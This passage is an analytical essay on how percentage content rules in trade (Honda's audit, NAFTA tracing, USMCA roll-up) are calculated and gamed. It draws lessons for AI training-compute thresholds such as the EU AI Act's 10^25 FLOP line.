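# How Percentage Content Rules Are Gamed, and What That Means for AI Compute Thresholds

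## How content percentages and compute thresholds are calculated

Content rules and compute thresholds are both legal rules based on a number. A content rule grants a benefit or permission only if a set percentage of a product or service is local. For example, a car might enter duty-free once 60% of its value comes from the region. A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty, presumption or ban applies, usually to the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Content rules have existed for decades, but compute thresholds are recent. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set an early one, and the European Union's AI Act added another in 2024. Under both kinds of rule, the firm usually does the calculation itself from its own records, so the definitions used in the calculation matter about as much as the percentage or threshold.

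### Why governments use these numbers

Governments mostly want jobs and factories from content rules. According to the OECD's topic page *Local content requirements*, governments introduced more than 340 localisation measures in the decade after the financial crisis, including over 145 new local content requirements. They did so despite long-standing, mostly negative evidence about the effects of such requirements on development and trade. The OECD's *Public Procurement, Trade and Industrial Policies*, which covers measures up to October 2025, also lists resilience, self-sufficiency and national security as newer motives.

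Trade agreements need content rules to stop outside exporters from avoiding tariffs. If two countries abolish tariffs between themselves, but one charges outsiders 2% and the other 20%, an outside exporter could ship goods to the first country, pay 2%, and send them on to the second duty-free. A rule of origin prevents this by setting a test for whether a good counts as made in the region.

Some origin tests don't use a percentage, and these can give odd results. The Congressional Research Service's *International Trade* (2020), a briefing for the US Congress, cites a 2012 analysis of the iPhone 4. The phone was worth $194.04 when it left the factory, and assembly in China contributed only $6.54 of that. US customs still treated it as Chinese, because China was where the parts last became a new and distinct product. A percentage test is based on value, and it also protects regional suppliers,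 since a manufacturer may drop a cheaper outside source to qualify.

AI regulators care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, but nobody can measure either before the model exists, so they look at the inputs used to build it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares computing power with data, algorithms and talent. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and talent is hard to quantify. Computing power comes from physical chips that an inspector can count and an owner can withhold, and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain.

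*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using training compute, the total number of operations that a rule counts towards making a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost (about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on the paper's 2024 assumptions), so a threshold based on it keeps small developers out of scope.

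The case for compute thresholds is weakest where it links compute to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is therefore a very crude proxy for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter, then use tests of the model itself to determine which safety measures its developer must take. Hooker, whose 2024 critique they answer, doubts the proxy more deeply and warns that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. The argument for compute is that better proxies, such as measured capabilities, are harder to obtain and become available later.

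### Four choices in every rule

Drafters of content rules and compute thresholds must decide what to count, what to divide it by (if anything), where to draw the boundary around the count, and what happens at the cut-off. A typical trade rule counts the value of materials from within a region, divides it by the price of the finished good, and waives the duty on goods at or above the cut-off. The EU's AI threshold counts the arithmetic operations that go into one model, without dividing them by anything. Above 10^25 operations, the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents.

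Both cut-offs are notches, where a small change in the measured quantity causes a large jump in obligations or benefits. On a $100 good with a 5% duty and a 60% rule, moving from 59.9% to 60% saves the importer $5. An importer that misses the cut-off loses no more than this, because it can ignore the agreement and pay the normal duty. The Congressional Research Service reports a forecast that some carmakers would do this under the 2020 North American agreement. Other content rules don't offer this option, because they make local content a condition of doing business at all, and a firm that falls short cannot sell in that market.

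### Three formulas for regional value content

Regional value content is the percentage of a good's value that counts as made in the region under a given formula. The US–Korea trade agreement offers three formulas, which the International Trade Administration's *Rules of Origin and Origin Procedures* (2023) sets out in full:

- Build-down: (price − non-originating materials) ÷ price
- Build-up: originating materials ÷ price
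- Net cost: (net cost − non-originating materials) ÷ net cost

"Originating" means legally counted as made in the region, regardless of the actual mix of inputs. "Price" means the good's adjusted value, which is roughly what the buyer pays minus international freight. Net cost is the producer's total cost, not including profit, minus items such as marketing, royalties, after-sales service and shipping. The US–Korea agreement allows the net cost formula only for cars, engines and car parts.

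A hypothetical good sells for $100. It contains $45 of foreign materials and $30 of regional materials. Labour and overhead come to $15, and the remaining $10 is profit and excluded costs, so the net cost is $90. The International Trade Administration's *Regional Value Content*, a guide for US exporters, gives figures for a hydraulic pump that allow the same comparison.

| Formula | $100 good | Hydraulic pump |
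|---|---|---|
| Build-down | (100 − 45) ÷ 100 = 55% | (30,500 − 11,000) ÷ 30,500 = 63.9% |
| Build-up | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | 9,000 ÷ 30,500 = 29.5% |
| Net cost | (90 − 45) ÷ 90 = 50% | (24,000 − 11,000) ÷ 24,000 = 54.2% |

The formulas give different percentages because they treat the $25 of labour, overhead and profit differently. Build-down counts everything except foreign material as regional, so it includes all $25. Build-up leaves the $25 out of the numerator but keeps it in the denominator. Net cost counts the labour and overhead as regional and excludes profit from both the numerator and the denominator.

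Drafters know that the formulas give different results, so they set different pass marks to compensate, but the adjustment is rough. Under one sample rule from the guide, which requires 35% by build-up or 45% by build-down, the pump fails the first test and comfortably passes the second. Under the old North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the usual marks were 60% by transaction value, which uses the same arithmetic as build-down, and 50% by net cost. The $100 good would have failed one of these tests and narrowly passed the other. The International Trade Administration's *NAFTA* records that the exporter or producer could choose the method for most goods.

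If a formula includes the price, changing the price changes the score. If the price of the $100 good rises to $112.50 and nothing changes in the factory, the build-down score rises from 55% to 60%, while the net cost score stays at 50%. An unrelated buyer's reluctance to pay more limits this, but two arms of one company can raise the price between them with a bookkeeping entry. NAFTA required the net cost method for cars and for any producer that sold more than 85% of such goods to related firms.

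The boundary can change the result just as easily. The US–Korea agreement lets a producer deduct freight within the region from the value of foreign materials. If $3 of the $45 is inland freight, the foreign value drops to $42 and the build-down score rises to 58%. Rules also differ on parts that mix regional and foreign inputs. Such a part may count as 100% regional once it passes its own test (roll-up), or its listed imported inputs may still count as foreign in the final good (tracing).

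Formulas with the same name can count different things. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement, also has a build-up formula, but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Rules of Origin* shows that its numerator includes labour, overhead, profit and other costs as well as materials. The $100 good would score 55% under this formula, compared with 30% under the US–Korea version. The Asia-Pacific agreement also tests each good individually, while the US–Korea text lets a carmaker average over a year's output of a model line, so a car below the threshold can pass if the average meets it.

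### Counting operations

AI rules measure compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps, such as multiplications or additions. This is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it completes 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 at the same pace would take about 53,000 such chips for a week, or about 1,000 of them for a year. A threshold on total operations treats those two projects alike, whereas a limit on speed would separate them.

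For a dense language model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 has a simple origin, which Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a research group's account of its methods, explains. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many again. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines to the AI Act, applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

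6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1/130 of 10^25. A token counts each time the model trains on it, so 61 billion tokens repeated 164 times count as about 10 trillion. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, P includes only the active ones.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, as number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation, where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs, so a developer that knows its chip-hours but guesses its utilisation could be off by a good margin. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can. The Commission accepts either method if, in the provider's best judgement, the estimate is within 30% of the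 true figure. A developer could therefore report 0.9 × 10^25 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

Two honest estimates of the compute used in the same training run should converge as the records improve. The build-down and build-up formulas used in trade would still give different results however good the records are, because they measure different things.

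Rules can differ permanently in how they define the training run. The Commission counts the operations used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away. In distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs, it leaves out the training of the parent model. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, the first large run, partly because later fine-tuning typically added about 1% more compute in 2024. But they also say such later improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Rules also differ in how they treat precision, the number of digits a chip carries in each operation. The Commission counts every operation equally, while US export rules on chips adjust for precision in their measure of speed, total processing performance (TPP).

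### Absolute thresholds and shares

Regional value content is a share, and 10^25 FLOP is an absolute threshold. The two go wrong in different ways.

A compute share is one category of computing power divided by a larger total, so changing either number changes the share. Suppose a company uses 20 of its 100 units of computing power for research and must reach 25%. It can add 6.7 units of research, cut other uses from 80 units to 60, or relabel 5 units of something else as research, which costs nothing. All three give 25%, but only the first yields more research, and the same problem affects any compute share.

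An absolute threshold has no denominator, so cutting or relabelling unrelated activity doesn't affect whether a model crosses it. But as training compute grows, a threshold set to cover a few exceptional models comes to cover many, even if nobody manipulates anything. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold roughly every nineteen months. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in its data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

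Some rules use both a share and a fixed number. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the limit is a third of a fixed number.

### Gaming, fraud and ordinary adaptation

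Gaming, which may be lawful, means changing the measured number without a matching change in what the rule is meant to affect. The $100 good described earlier has a build-down score of 55%. If the pass mark is 60%, the producer could reach it by replacing $5 of foreign parts with regional ones, which is ordinary adaptation and the purpose of the rule. It could also invoice a sister company at $112.50, which is gaming, or declare $40 of foreign parts when the true figure is $45, which is fraud. Customs officers see 60% in each case. Trade agreements address false declarations directly. Under the US–Korea agreement, a country that finds a pattern of false or unsupported declarations may suspend the tariff preference on identical goods until the firm complies.

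The line between lawful use and manipulation is less clear than the example suggests. A pump maker that chooses the build-down formula over the build-up formula changes only its score, but the treaty allows that choice and sets a separate pass mark for each formula. It seems fairer to call this lawful use of a generous formula than manipulation.

Efficiency is the hard case for compute thresholds, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which lowers the count without lowering the risk. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress, since developers would pursue efficiency with or without a threshold. They argue that deliberate avoidance is self-defeating because, with the algorithm held fixed, less compute means a weaker model. That seems right for operations that are counted. It is less reassuring for operations that a developer can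 move outside the count, such as training a parent model for distillation, because they still add capability. The existence of this route does not show whether anyone has used it to stay under a threshold.

A firm wants a high number under a content rule, which rewards it for being above the line, but a developer wants a low one under most compute rules, which impose burdens above the line. Missing records therefore tend to hurt the firm but help the developer. The Asia-Pacific agreement counts material of undetermined origin as foreign, and under the US–Korea text an importer that fails to supply the requested proof can lose the preference, so a trader has good reason to document each regional part. Leaving an operation out of a compute estimate lowers the total, and the regulator has to find the omission.

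## Car content rules in North America, from the Honda audit to the 2022 panel

Since 1989, three successive trade agreements have set the content rule for cars traded within North America. The Canada–US Free Trade Agreement required 50% local content. Its successor, NAFTA, added Mexico in 1994 and raised the figure in steps to 62.5%. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced NAFTA in 2020 and raised it to 75%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because each agreement also changed which costs and parts count. The main disputes have been about how to count content, particularly when a large part, such as an engine, contains both regional and foreign inputs.

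### The audit of Honda's Ontario Civics

Honda began building cars in Alliston, Ontario, in 1986 and shipped many of them to the United States. The engines at the centre of the later dispute came from Honda's plant in Anna, Ohio. To enter the US duty-free under the 1989 agreement, a car had to pass this test:

(originating materials + direct cost of processing) ÷ (all materials + direct cost of processing) ≥ 50%

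Some accounts of the case attribute the 50% figure to the wrong treaty. The summary of Dufey and Ryan's teaching case, *NAFTA: Honda Motor Company or Free Trade in the Real World*, places it in the US–Canadian Auto Pact, an older agreement on trade in cars. Customs was applying the 1989 US–Canada Free Trade Agreement, as two sources show: the record of a July 1991 Senate Finance Committee hearing, *Enforcing Rules of Origin Requirements Under the United States-Canada Free Trade Agreement* (1991), and a law-journal article by Cantin and Lowenfeld, *Rules of Origin, the Canada-U.S. FTA, and the Honda Case* (1993).

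The mistake is easy to make because the Auto Pact also used 50%. John Simpson, a Treasury official, explained the difference to the senators. Under the Auto Pact, foreign materials could make up no more than half of a car's value, and everything else counted as local, including profit, advertising and executive bonuses. Parts makers thought this too lax, so the negotiators of the 1989 agreement kept the 50% threshold but counted only regional materials and actual processing costs.

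The $100 good from the previous section consists of $45 of foreign materials, $30 of regional materials, $15 of labour and overhead, and $10 of profit and excluded costs. Under the Auto Pact's method, it passes comfortably, with 45% foreign content against a limit of 50%. Under the 1989 formula, it scores (30 + 15) ÷ (30 + 45 + 15), which is exactly 50%. It would fail if an auditor rejected even $1 of the labour and overhead.

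In the spring of 1990, US Customs began auditing Honda, the first carmaker it had audited under the agreement. The audit covered cars imported between January 1989 and March 1990. In June 1991, the *New York Times* published details of a leaked memorandum from the Customs commissioner to the Treasury, which put the cars' North American content at 38% and the unpaid duty at about $20 million. At the hearing the next month, Senator Donald Riegle of Michigan accused Honda of systematic cheating. The commissioner, Carol Hallett, answered that Customs had found no fraud and had not finished the audit. Her director of audits said his findings had generally not changed since the memorandum, but that some legal issues were still under review.

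### Which costs counted, and what happened to the engine

One of those issues was the meaning of "direct cost of processing". The agreement defined it as costs directly incurred in production, or costs that "can reasonably be allocated to" production. It included some costs, such as supervision on the factory floor, and excluded others, such as advertising, but did not mention a purchasing department or other production support. Honda read the definition as covering most production-related costs. Customs ruled in December 1991 that the wording about reasonable allocation did not extend the definition to indirect costs.

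Suppose that, for the $100 good, Customs treats $5 of the $15 as indirect. That $5 drops out of the top and bottom of the fraction, and the score falls to 40 ÷ 85, or 47.1%. Hallett told the senators that the treatment of interest payments alone could move a car to either side of 50%.

Cantin and Lowenfeld criticize Customs but accept that some of Honda's claims were open to question. Honda had claimed local credit for technical assistance, which consisted mostly of training by engineers from its Japanese parent, and for royalties that the American subsidiary paid to that parent. Customs disallowed the royalties as indirect. Another ruling baffled the two lawyers. When Customs valued certain engine components, it seems to have included the foreign parts inside them but left out both the US and Canadian parts and Honda's own cost of making the components.

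These decisions mattered so much because the engine had to pass its own 50% test. Its whole value counted as North American in the car's score if it passed, and none of it did if it failed. Honda of Canada had argued for using the engine's actual North American content, but Customs held that the agreement did not allow this.

A hypothetical car with $10,000 in materials and processing costs shows the size of the jump. The engine accounts for $2,000 of that, and $4,200 of the remaining $8,000 is regional. If the engine is 51% regional, the full $2,000 counts and the car scores (4,200 + 2,000) ÷ 10,000, or 62%. If the engine is 49% regional, none of it counts and the car scores 42%. The car's actual regional content is about 52% in both cases. A $40 difference in the engine's regional content therefore moves the car's score by 20 percentage points, and an accountant can produce that difference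 by reclassifying a small overhead cost.

Customs concluded that the Ohio engines did not qualify. Its Canadian counterpart, Revenue Canada, applied the same treaty and concluded that they did, in a ruling also dated 27 February 1992. Revenue Canada had published detailed guidance and a standard questionnaire for companies in December 1988, just before the agreement took effect. It had already audited US-built Honda cars, motorcycles and lawnmowers and passed all of them. The interim US regulations, by contrast, did little more than restate the treaty. The final ones appeared in January 1992, nearly two years after the last of the cars in the Customs audit had crossed the border.

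Dufey and Ryan put the resulting bill at $18.6 million for 91,506 Civics, or about $203 a car. At the ordinary US car duty of 2.5%, that implies an import value of roughly $8,100 each. For comparison, Honda told the Senate committee that as of August 1991, before the audit was finished, over 100 of its staff had spent more than 11,000 hours on it and Customs auditors had spent 31 working days at its sites.

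Honda claimed costs under an ambiguous definition. One government accepted its engines and the other rejected them, and Customs testified that it had found no fraud, so the case should not be treated as documented manipulation. Riegle argued that a company that declares more than 50% and turns out to have less has cheated. That would be true if the company had known how Customs would count, but the evidence from the hearing suggests that Customs was still deciding.

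The senators also discussed a practice that would have been gaming, in which a parent company underprices the parts it sells to its own factory abroad. If the parent invoices the $45 of foreign materials in the $100 good at $40, the score under the 1989 formula rises from 50% to 52.9%, although nothing in the factory has changed. Simpson said that importers had to declare the same value for customs and for income tax, which removes some of the temptation because a lower declared value means higher taxable profit in the United States. Customs could also refuse duty-free treatment if an overseas affiliate withheld its records. The committee raised underpricing as a general risk with multinational groups, and Customs did not report finding it at Honda.

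### NAFTA: total cost and a list of traced parts

Simpson told the committee that the Treasury was already using the audits to guide its position in the NAFTA negotiations, and that the US wanted both a higher percentage and more precise definitions. According to Weiler and Cho's course materials, *The Law of Regional Economic Integration in the American Hemisphere* (2006), NAFTA raised the required percentage for cars, light trucks and their engines and transmissions from 50% to 62.5% in two steps over eight years. A company that built a new plant for a type of vehicle it had not made in the region before could stay at 50% for five years.

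The switch to net cost ended the argument over direct and indirect costs, because every cost now counted unless it was on a short list of exclusions. The cost of running a purchasing department now counted, for example. The exclusions included royalties and interest at rates more than seven percentage points above the government's borrowing rate. These distinctions were arbitrary, but a company could now calculate its score before it shipped a car, which Honda had been unable to do.

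The larger change concerned roll-up, which the 1989 agreement had allowed for parts such as engines. Johnson (2023), in *How the US Lost the Fight Over Automotive Rules of Origin*, gives the example of an engine with Japanese piston heads. If at least half of the engine's value was regional, the piston heads did not count as foreign content in the car's calculation. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler thought that Toyota and Honda, which had recently opened North American plants, were abusing roll-up. Johnson, who advised the Canadian government during the NAFTA talks, reports the complaint but gives no figures for how much foreign content the two companies rolled up. Because the 1989 rule allowed roll-up, the complaint was about lawful use of a generous formula.

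The three US companies insisted on tracing instead, and an annex to NAFTA listed the tariff categories of car parts to which tracing applied. Suppose a brake maker builds an imported $20 component into a $100 brake and sells the brake to a carmaker. The brake maker reports the $20 to the carmaker, which adds it to its total of foreign materials. Tracing removed the all-or-nothing threshold that had counted against Honda's engine, because it no longer mattered whether a part was 49% or 51% regional. Roll-up still applied to most goods outside the car industry.

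NAFTA also had a general rule against evasion. A good lost its originating status if the authorities could show, on a preponderance of the evidence, that the producer had adopted a production or pricing practice to circumvent the rules. The authorities therefore had to prove a motive, which was hard when nearly every sourcing decision also had a commercial reason.

Tracing had two weaknesses even when nobody cheated. The first was its list of import categories. Johnson (2021) explains in *Canada and Mexico Should not Need to Defend Rollup* that a car's foreign value included only imports in the listed categories, so any other import did not count as foreign. For example, a car with a net cost of $20,000 and $7,500 of listed imports scores 62.5%. If the carmaker replaces a $1,000 regional part with an unlisted import, the score is still 62.5%, although actual regional content has fallen to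 57.5%. Negotiators drew up the list in the early 1990s, so it could not include components that carmakers adopted later. The more of these components a car contained, the less reliably a 62.5% score reflected its regional content. The Trump administration wanted to end tracing because it considered the list too short.

An importer could in principle have exploited the gaps by declaring a part under a neighbouring tariff category that was not on the list, but Johnson does not describe anyone doing so.

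The rule's other weakness was its paperwork. A carmaker needed the import value of a component that might have entered the region several suppliers earlier, through a company it had no dealings with, and every firm in between had to pass the figure along. Johnson calls the system cumbersome but says Toyota and Honda had little trouble with it, because they had simpler supply chains and large networks of North American suppliers. The Detroit companies had demanded the rule as a check on these two Japanese rivals, but complying with it became a routine cost for the whole industry, including Detroit.

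### The USMCA: 75%, core parts and roll-up again

The USMCA dropped tracing for all but a few minor categories of vehicle and brought back roll-up. In exchange, the requirement for a petrol car rose in stages from 62.5% to 75%, which it reached in July 2023. The agreement kept the net cost method. It also named core parts: the engine, transmission, body and chassis, axles, suspension, steering and, in electric vehicles, the battery. Each of these must qualify as originating, or the car fails whatever its overall percentage.

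Johnson follows the Japanese piston heads through all three agreements, assuming each time that the engine around them qualifies.

| Agreement | Requirement for a car | Japanese piston heads in a qualifying engine |
|---|---|---|
| Canada–US (1989) | 50% of materials and direct processing | Count as regional |
| NAFTA (1994) | 62.5% of net cost, after phase-in | Count as foreign |
| USMCA (2020) | 75% of net cost, after phase-in | Count as regional |

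Roll-up can greatly increase the share of a typical car that counts as regional. Suppose a car has a net cost of $20,000. The carmaker buys $5,000 of foreign parts directly and uses $10,000 of core parts, each of which is 75% regional and so just qualifies. The other $5,000 is regional parts, labour and overhead.

With roll-up, the core parts count as fully regional, and only the $5,000 is foreign:

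(20,000 − 5,000) ÷ 20,000 = 75%

Without roll-up, the $2,500 of foreign material inside the core parts counts as well:

(20,000 − 7,500) ÷ 20,000 = 62.5%

The car passes under the first method and misses by a wide margin under the second. The two results differ by the core parts' share of net cost multiplied by their foreign share, here 50% × 25%, or 12.5 percentage points. That happens to equal the difference between the NAFTA and USMCA requirements, so for this car, a 75% rule with roll-up requires the same actual regional content as a 62.5% rule that counts every foreign part.

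Actual content can fall further if roll-up applies at more than one stage. Suppose half the value of the core parts, $5,000, comes from smaller parts that themselves qualified at 75%. These contain another $1,250 of foreign material, which the supplier did not count as foreign when calculating the engine's score. The car still scores 75%, but its actual regional content is now 56.25%.

Roll-up also changes suppliers' incentives. An engine that is 90% regional earns the carmaker no more credit than one at 75%. If all the core parts in the example were at 90%, their makers could replace $1,500 of regional inputs with foreign ones without changing the car's score. Under tracing, each dollar of listed imports lowered the score. Roll-up allows suppliers to make this substitution without a false declaration or a contrived price, which is a lot of leeway if the aim is to keep work in the region.

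### The dispute over core parts

By April 2021, less than a year after the USMCA took effect, US Customs reportedly intended to subtract any foreign content inside a part from the car's score. Mexico requested formal talks that year, and Canada supported it. The US government accepted that a core part could qualify with 75% regional content, but maintained that the test for core parts was separate from the calculation for the whole car. Under this reading, the remaining 25% of a qualifying part still did not count as regional content in the car's score. For the example car, the US method gives 62.5% and the Canadian and Mexican method gives 75%.

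A dispute panel ruled for Canada and Mexico in December 2022, and the decision became public the next month. According to Johnson, the panel drew on Article 4.5(4), the agreement's general provision on roll-up, which excludes from a good's foreign content any foreign materials "used to produce originating materials" that later go into the good. An engine that has passed its test is an originating material, and the car is the good, so the provision covers this case directly. The detailed regulations that all three governments had agreed on support this reading. The Canadian version, the Government of Canada's *CUSMA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2020), has a section headed "Roll-up of originating materials" among its requirements for passenger vehicles and light trucks.

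The panel also considered an email that the lead US negotiator sent to the lead Canadian negotiator shortly before the agreement took effect, which acknowledged that roll-up applied. The US argued that the email was irrelevant. The panel disagreed and used it as a supplementary means of interpretation, the treaty-law term for outside evidence that helps to confirm or settle what a text means.

The complaint behind the US position has some force, whatever its legal merits. A voter or parts worker who hears that cars must be 75% North American would not expect the example car, at 62.5%, to pass, but it does. On this view the rule is too loose, because the 75% is an accounting figure that can exceed the car's actual North American content, and the shortfall is largest in the most valuable parts.

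Johnson replies that the negotiators gave up tracing and accepted roll-up in exchange for raising the requirement by 12.5 points, so a government that keeps the 75% but removes roll-up is keeping its gain from the bargain while taking back what it gave. He also makes a practical argument, that roll-up spares a carmaker from having to find out what is inside parts made by firms it does not deal with. Johnson is hardly neutral, given his past work for the Canadian government, but the treaty text and the US negotiator's own email support his account, and he seems right about what the parties agreed. Even so, the rule still lets foreign content inside qualifying parts count toward the 75%. Governments that wanted 75% actual content could have written a rule for that, but they would have needed something like tracing, with a better list, to enforce it.

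### An estimate from Mexican tax records

López Espino (2024), in *Production Networks and Rules of Origin*, tries to measure how many firms in Mexico depend on roll-up. Her main source is value-added tax receipts, which record sales between Mexican firms. She links them to customs records, which give imports and exports by product, and to firms' annual tax declarations. The tax data do not show labour costs directly, so she estimates them using ratios from an economic census. The combined data map Mexican manufacturing in 2017, with 174,261 firms and about three million buyer–supplier links.

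From this map she picks out 13 vehicle assemblers that each exported more than 500 vehicles, ten of which make light vehicles, and traces their supply chains backwards. She then turns the text of NAFTA and the USMCA into a program that tests whether each firm's product originates. The program starts with the suppliers furthest from the assembler and works forward, because whether a part qualifies affects the score of any product that contains it.

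Sourcing stays fixed throughout. The study takes the purchases that firms made in 2017, when NAFTA was in force, and asks how they would have fared under other rules. It is an accounting exercise, as López Espino says herself, and it does not predict how firms would respond. Some would change suppliers, and others would pay the tariff instead of complying. The shares of firms that comply come out as follows, under her labels:

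| Group | NAFTA | USMCA with roll-up | USMCA without roll-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire supply chain | 98.3% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Auto firms (makers of parts or vehicles) | 76.9% | 62.8% | 38.5% |
| Assemblers only | 97.9% | 88.4% | 88.1% |

López Espino concludes that parts makers had the most at stake in the panel's decision. Compliance among auto firms would have been half its NAFTA level under the US interpretation, but with roll-up it fell by only 14 percentage points. Roll-up made almost no difference for assemblers. She remarks that one paragraph in an appendix to the agreement seems to have mattered more than much of the elaborate rulemaking around it.

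There is some doubt about who gains from roll-up. The dispute was over the calculation for the finished car, so one would expect roll-up to affect the assemblers. A simple count of 13 assemblers also cannot produce 97.9%, since 12 out of 13 is 92.3%, although 76.9% and 38.5% match 10 and 5 out of 13. The study may be counting products or weighting firms, and 62.8% does not match any whole number out of 13. Alternatively, the labels for the last two groups may be swapped. If so, about half the assemblers depended on roll-up or a laxer rule, while parts makers as a group were barely affected. Either way, one group's compliance drops by about 24 points without roll-up.

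The comparison with NAFTA is less reliable than the comparison with and without roll-up. López Espino describes NAFTA as already allowing roll-up for engines and transmissions, but the treaty text that Weiler and Cho reproduce exempts light vehicles from roll-up and applies tracing to them, as Johnson also says. If López Espino's program gave NAFTA cars a roll-up they did not have, the NAFTA column may be too high or too low, depending on how many of their imports were on the list. The data also stop at the Mexican border, so they show that a firm bought a part from a US supplier but not what that supplier bought from China.

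Under the USMCA, firms certify origin themselves, with no fixed form, and the importing country may ask for documents or carry out an audit. López Espino points out that value-added tax receipts could confirm much of what firms declare, since buyers and sellers report the same transactions. Canada and Mexico have such a tax, but the United States, the main destination for the cars, does not.

### Where the 2026 review left the car rules

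The argument continued after the panel's decision, with Johnson urging US carmakers in January 2023 to press their government to comply fully. The USMCA came up for a joint review in July 2026. The United States had already indicated that it would not approve an automatic continuation, according to Scripps News' *The US, Canada and Mexico begin bumpy negotiations to renew North American trade pact* (2026). On 1 July it declined to renew the agreement in its current form. The USMCA stays in force until 2036, with a review every year, as Mendoza (2026) reports in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*.

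The 75% requirement and the roll-up provision therefore remain in the treaty but are open to negotiation. The most detailed account of the negotiations is *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Rules of Origin* (2026) by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals. The US and Mexico finished a third round of talks on 23 July, with rules of origin, cars, steel and aluminium on the agenda. They planned a fourth round for September, then moved it to October. In early November Mexico's economy secretary said his government was still waiting for it, and ICPA could find no date as of 8 November. The US International Trade Commission has also opened an investigation of the car rules, due in 2027.

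Meeting the rule has also become a less reliable way to avoid duty. The United States now charges separate duties of 25% on vehicles and parts under a national security law. *Auto Tariffs Hit North America Supply Chain* (Mendoza, 2026) describes how these duties apply to production that crosses the borders between Michigan, Ontario and Mexico. When Honda lost its case, the duty at stake was about $203 a car. A full 25% duty on a car worth $20,000 at the border would be $5,000, so a change in how that duty treats regional content could now matter more to a carmaker than a few points on its USMCA score.

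## Why a higher required percentage can reduce local content

A carmaker that finds the USMCA's 75% requirement too expensive can pay the ordinary duty instead, which is only 2.5% on a passenger car entering the United States. A carmaker that pays the duty no longer has a reason to buy regional parts that cost more than foreign ones, including parts it bought only to meet the old, lower requirement. Raising the percentage therefore increases regional content at firms that keep complying and reduces it at some of those that stop, and past some point the reduction is larger than the increase.

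A firm that responds this way gives up the benefit and buys what it likes, which is neither gaming nor fraud. Developers have the same option wherever they can move outside a compute rule's reach.

### Grossman's ambiguous result

In *The Theory of Domestic Content Protection and Content Preference* (1981), the economist Gene Grossman examined whether a content rule helps the industry it protects, measured by the combined value added of parts makers and final assemblers. A slightly higher requirement increases demand for domestic parts, but it also makes the finished product more expensive, so assemblers sell less of it. Grossman showed that the combined value added can rise or fall.

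The outcome of a stricter rule depends on how much more parts makers produce when their prices rise and how far final production drops when parts cost more (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2023, *The Unintended Consequences of High Regional Content Requirements*). If parts makers have little spare capacity, for example, a stricter rule mostly raises prices, and assembly shrinks without much extra parts production to make up for it.

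In Grossman's analysis, parts production normally still rises, and the loss comes from assembly. Head and his co-authors find that parts production itself can fall, even if the region assembles as many cars as before.

### One carmaker's choice

Suppose a plant in Mexico sells all its cars to the United States for $20,000 each. Half of that value is regional under any rule, because assembly, seats and body panels are cheapest nearby. The plant can buy its engine ($3,000) and transmission ($2,000) either in the region or from Japan. The regional engine costs $200 more than the Japanese one, and the regional transmission costs $400 more. A car that doesn't qualify pays $500 in duty. (The example ignores the separate rule on core parts and the small effect of these price differences on the car's total value.)

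With no content rule, the plant buys both parts from Japan and the car is 50% regional. Under a 62.5% rule, the plant switches to the regional engine, which brings the car to 65%. The switch costs $200 and saves $500 in duty. Under a 75% rule, the plant would need the regional transmission as well, and the two parts together would cost $600 more, which is more than the duty. The plant therefore pays the duty and goes back to buying both parts from Japan. The higher requirement has cut the car's regional content from 65% to 50%.

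The transmission alone would add only $400, which is less than the duty. But the plant owes either the full duty or none of it, so it has to compare the duty with the total extra cost of all the parts it buys to qualify.

### The model step by step

Head, Mayer and Melitz (2022), in *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin*, extend this reasoning to a car with a very large number of parts. Each part has a regional cost and a foreign cost, which vary at random from part to part. Two numbers describe the firm's situation. The first, δ, is the average cost of foreign parts relative to regional ones, so a firm that can get foreign parts cheaply has a low δ. The second, θ, is higher when costs vary less between parts.

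With no rule, the firm buys each part wherever it is cheaper. The regional share of its parts, s, and its total parts cost, C₀, are then

s = 1 ÷ (1 + δ^(−θ))

C₀ = s^(1/θ)

If a rule requires a larger share R, the firm switches more parts to regional suppliers, starting with those where the foreign price advantage is smallest. Its parts cost becomes

C(R) = R^((1+θ)/θ) + δ × (1 − R)^((1+θ)/θ)

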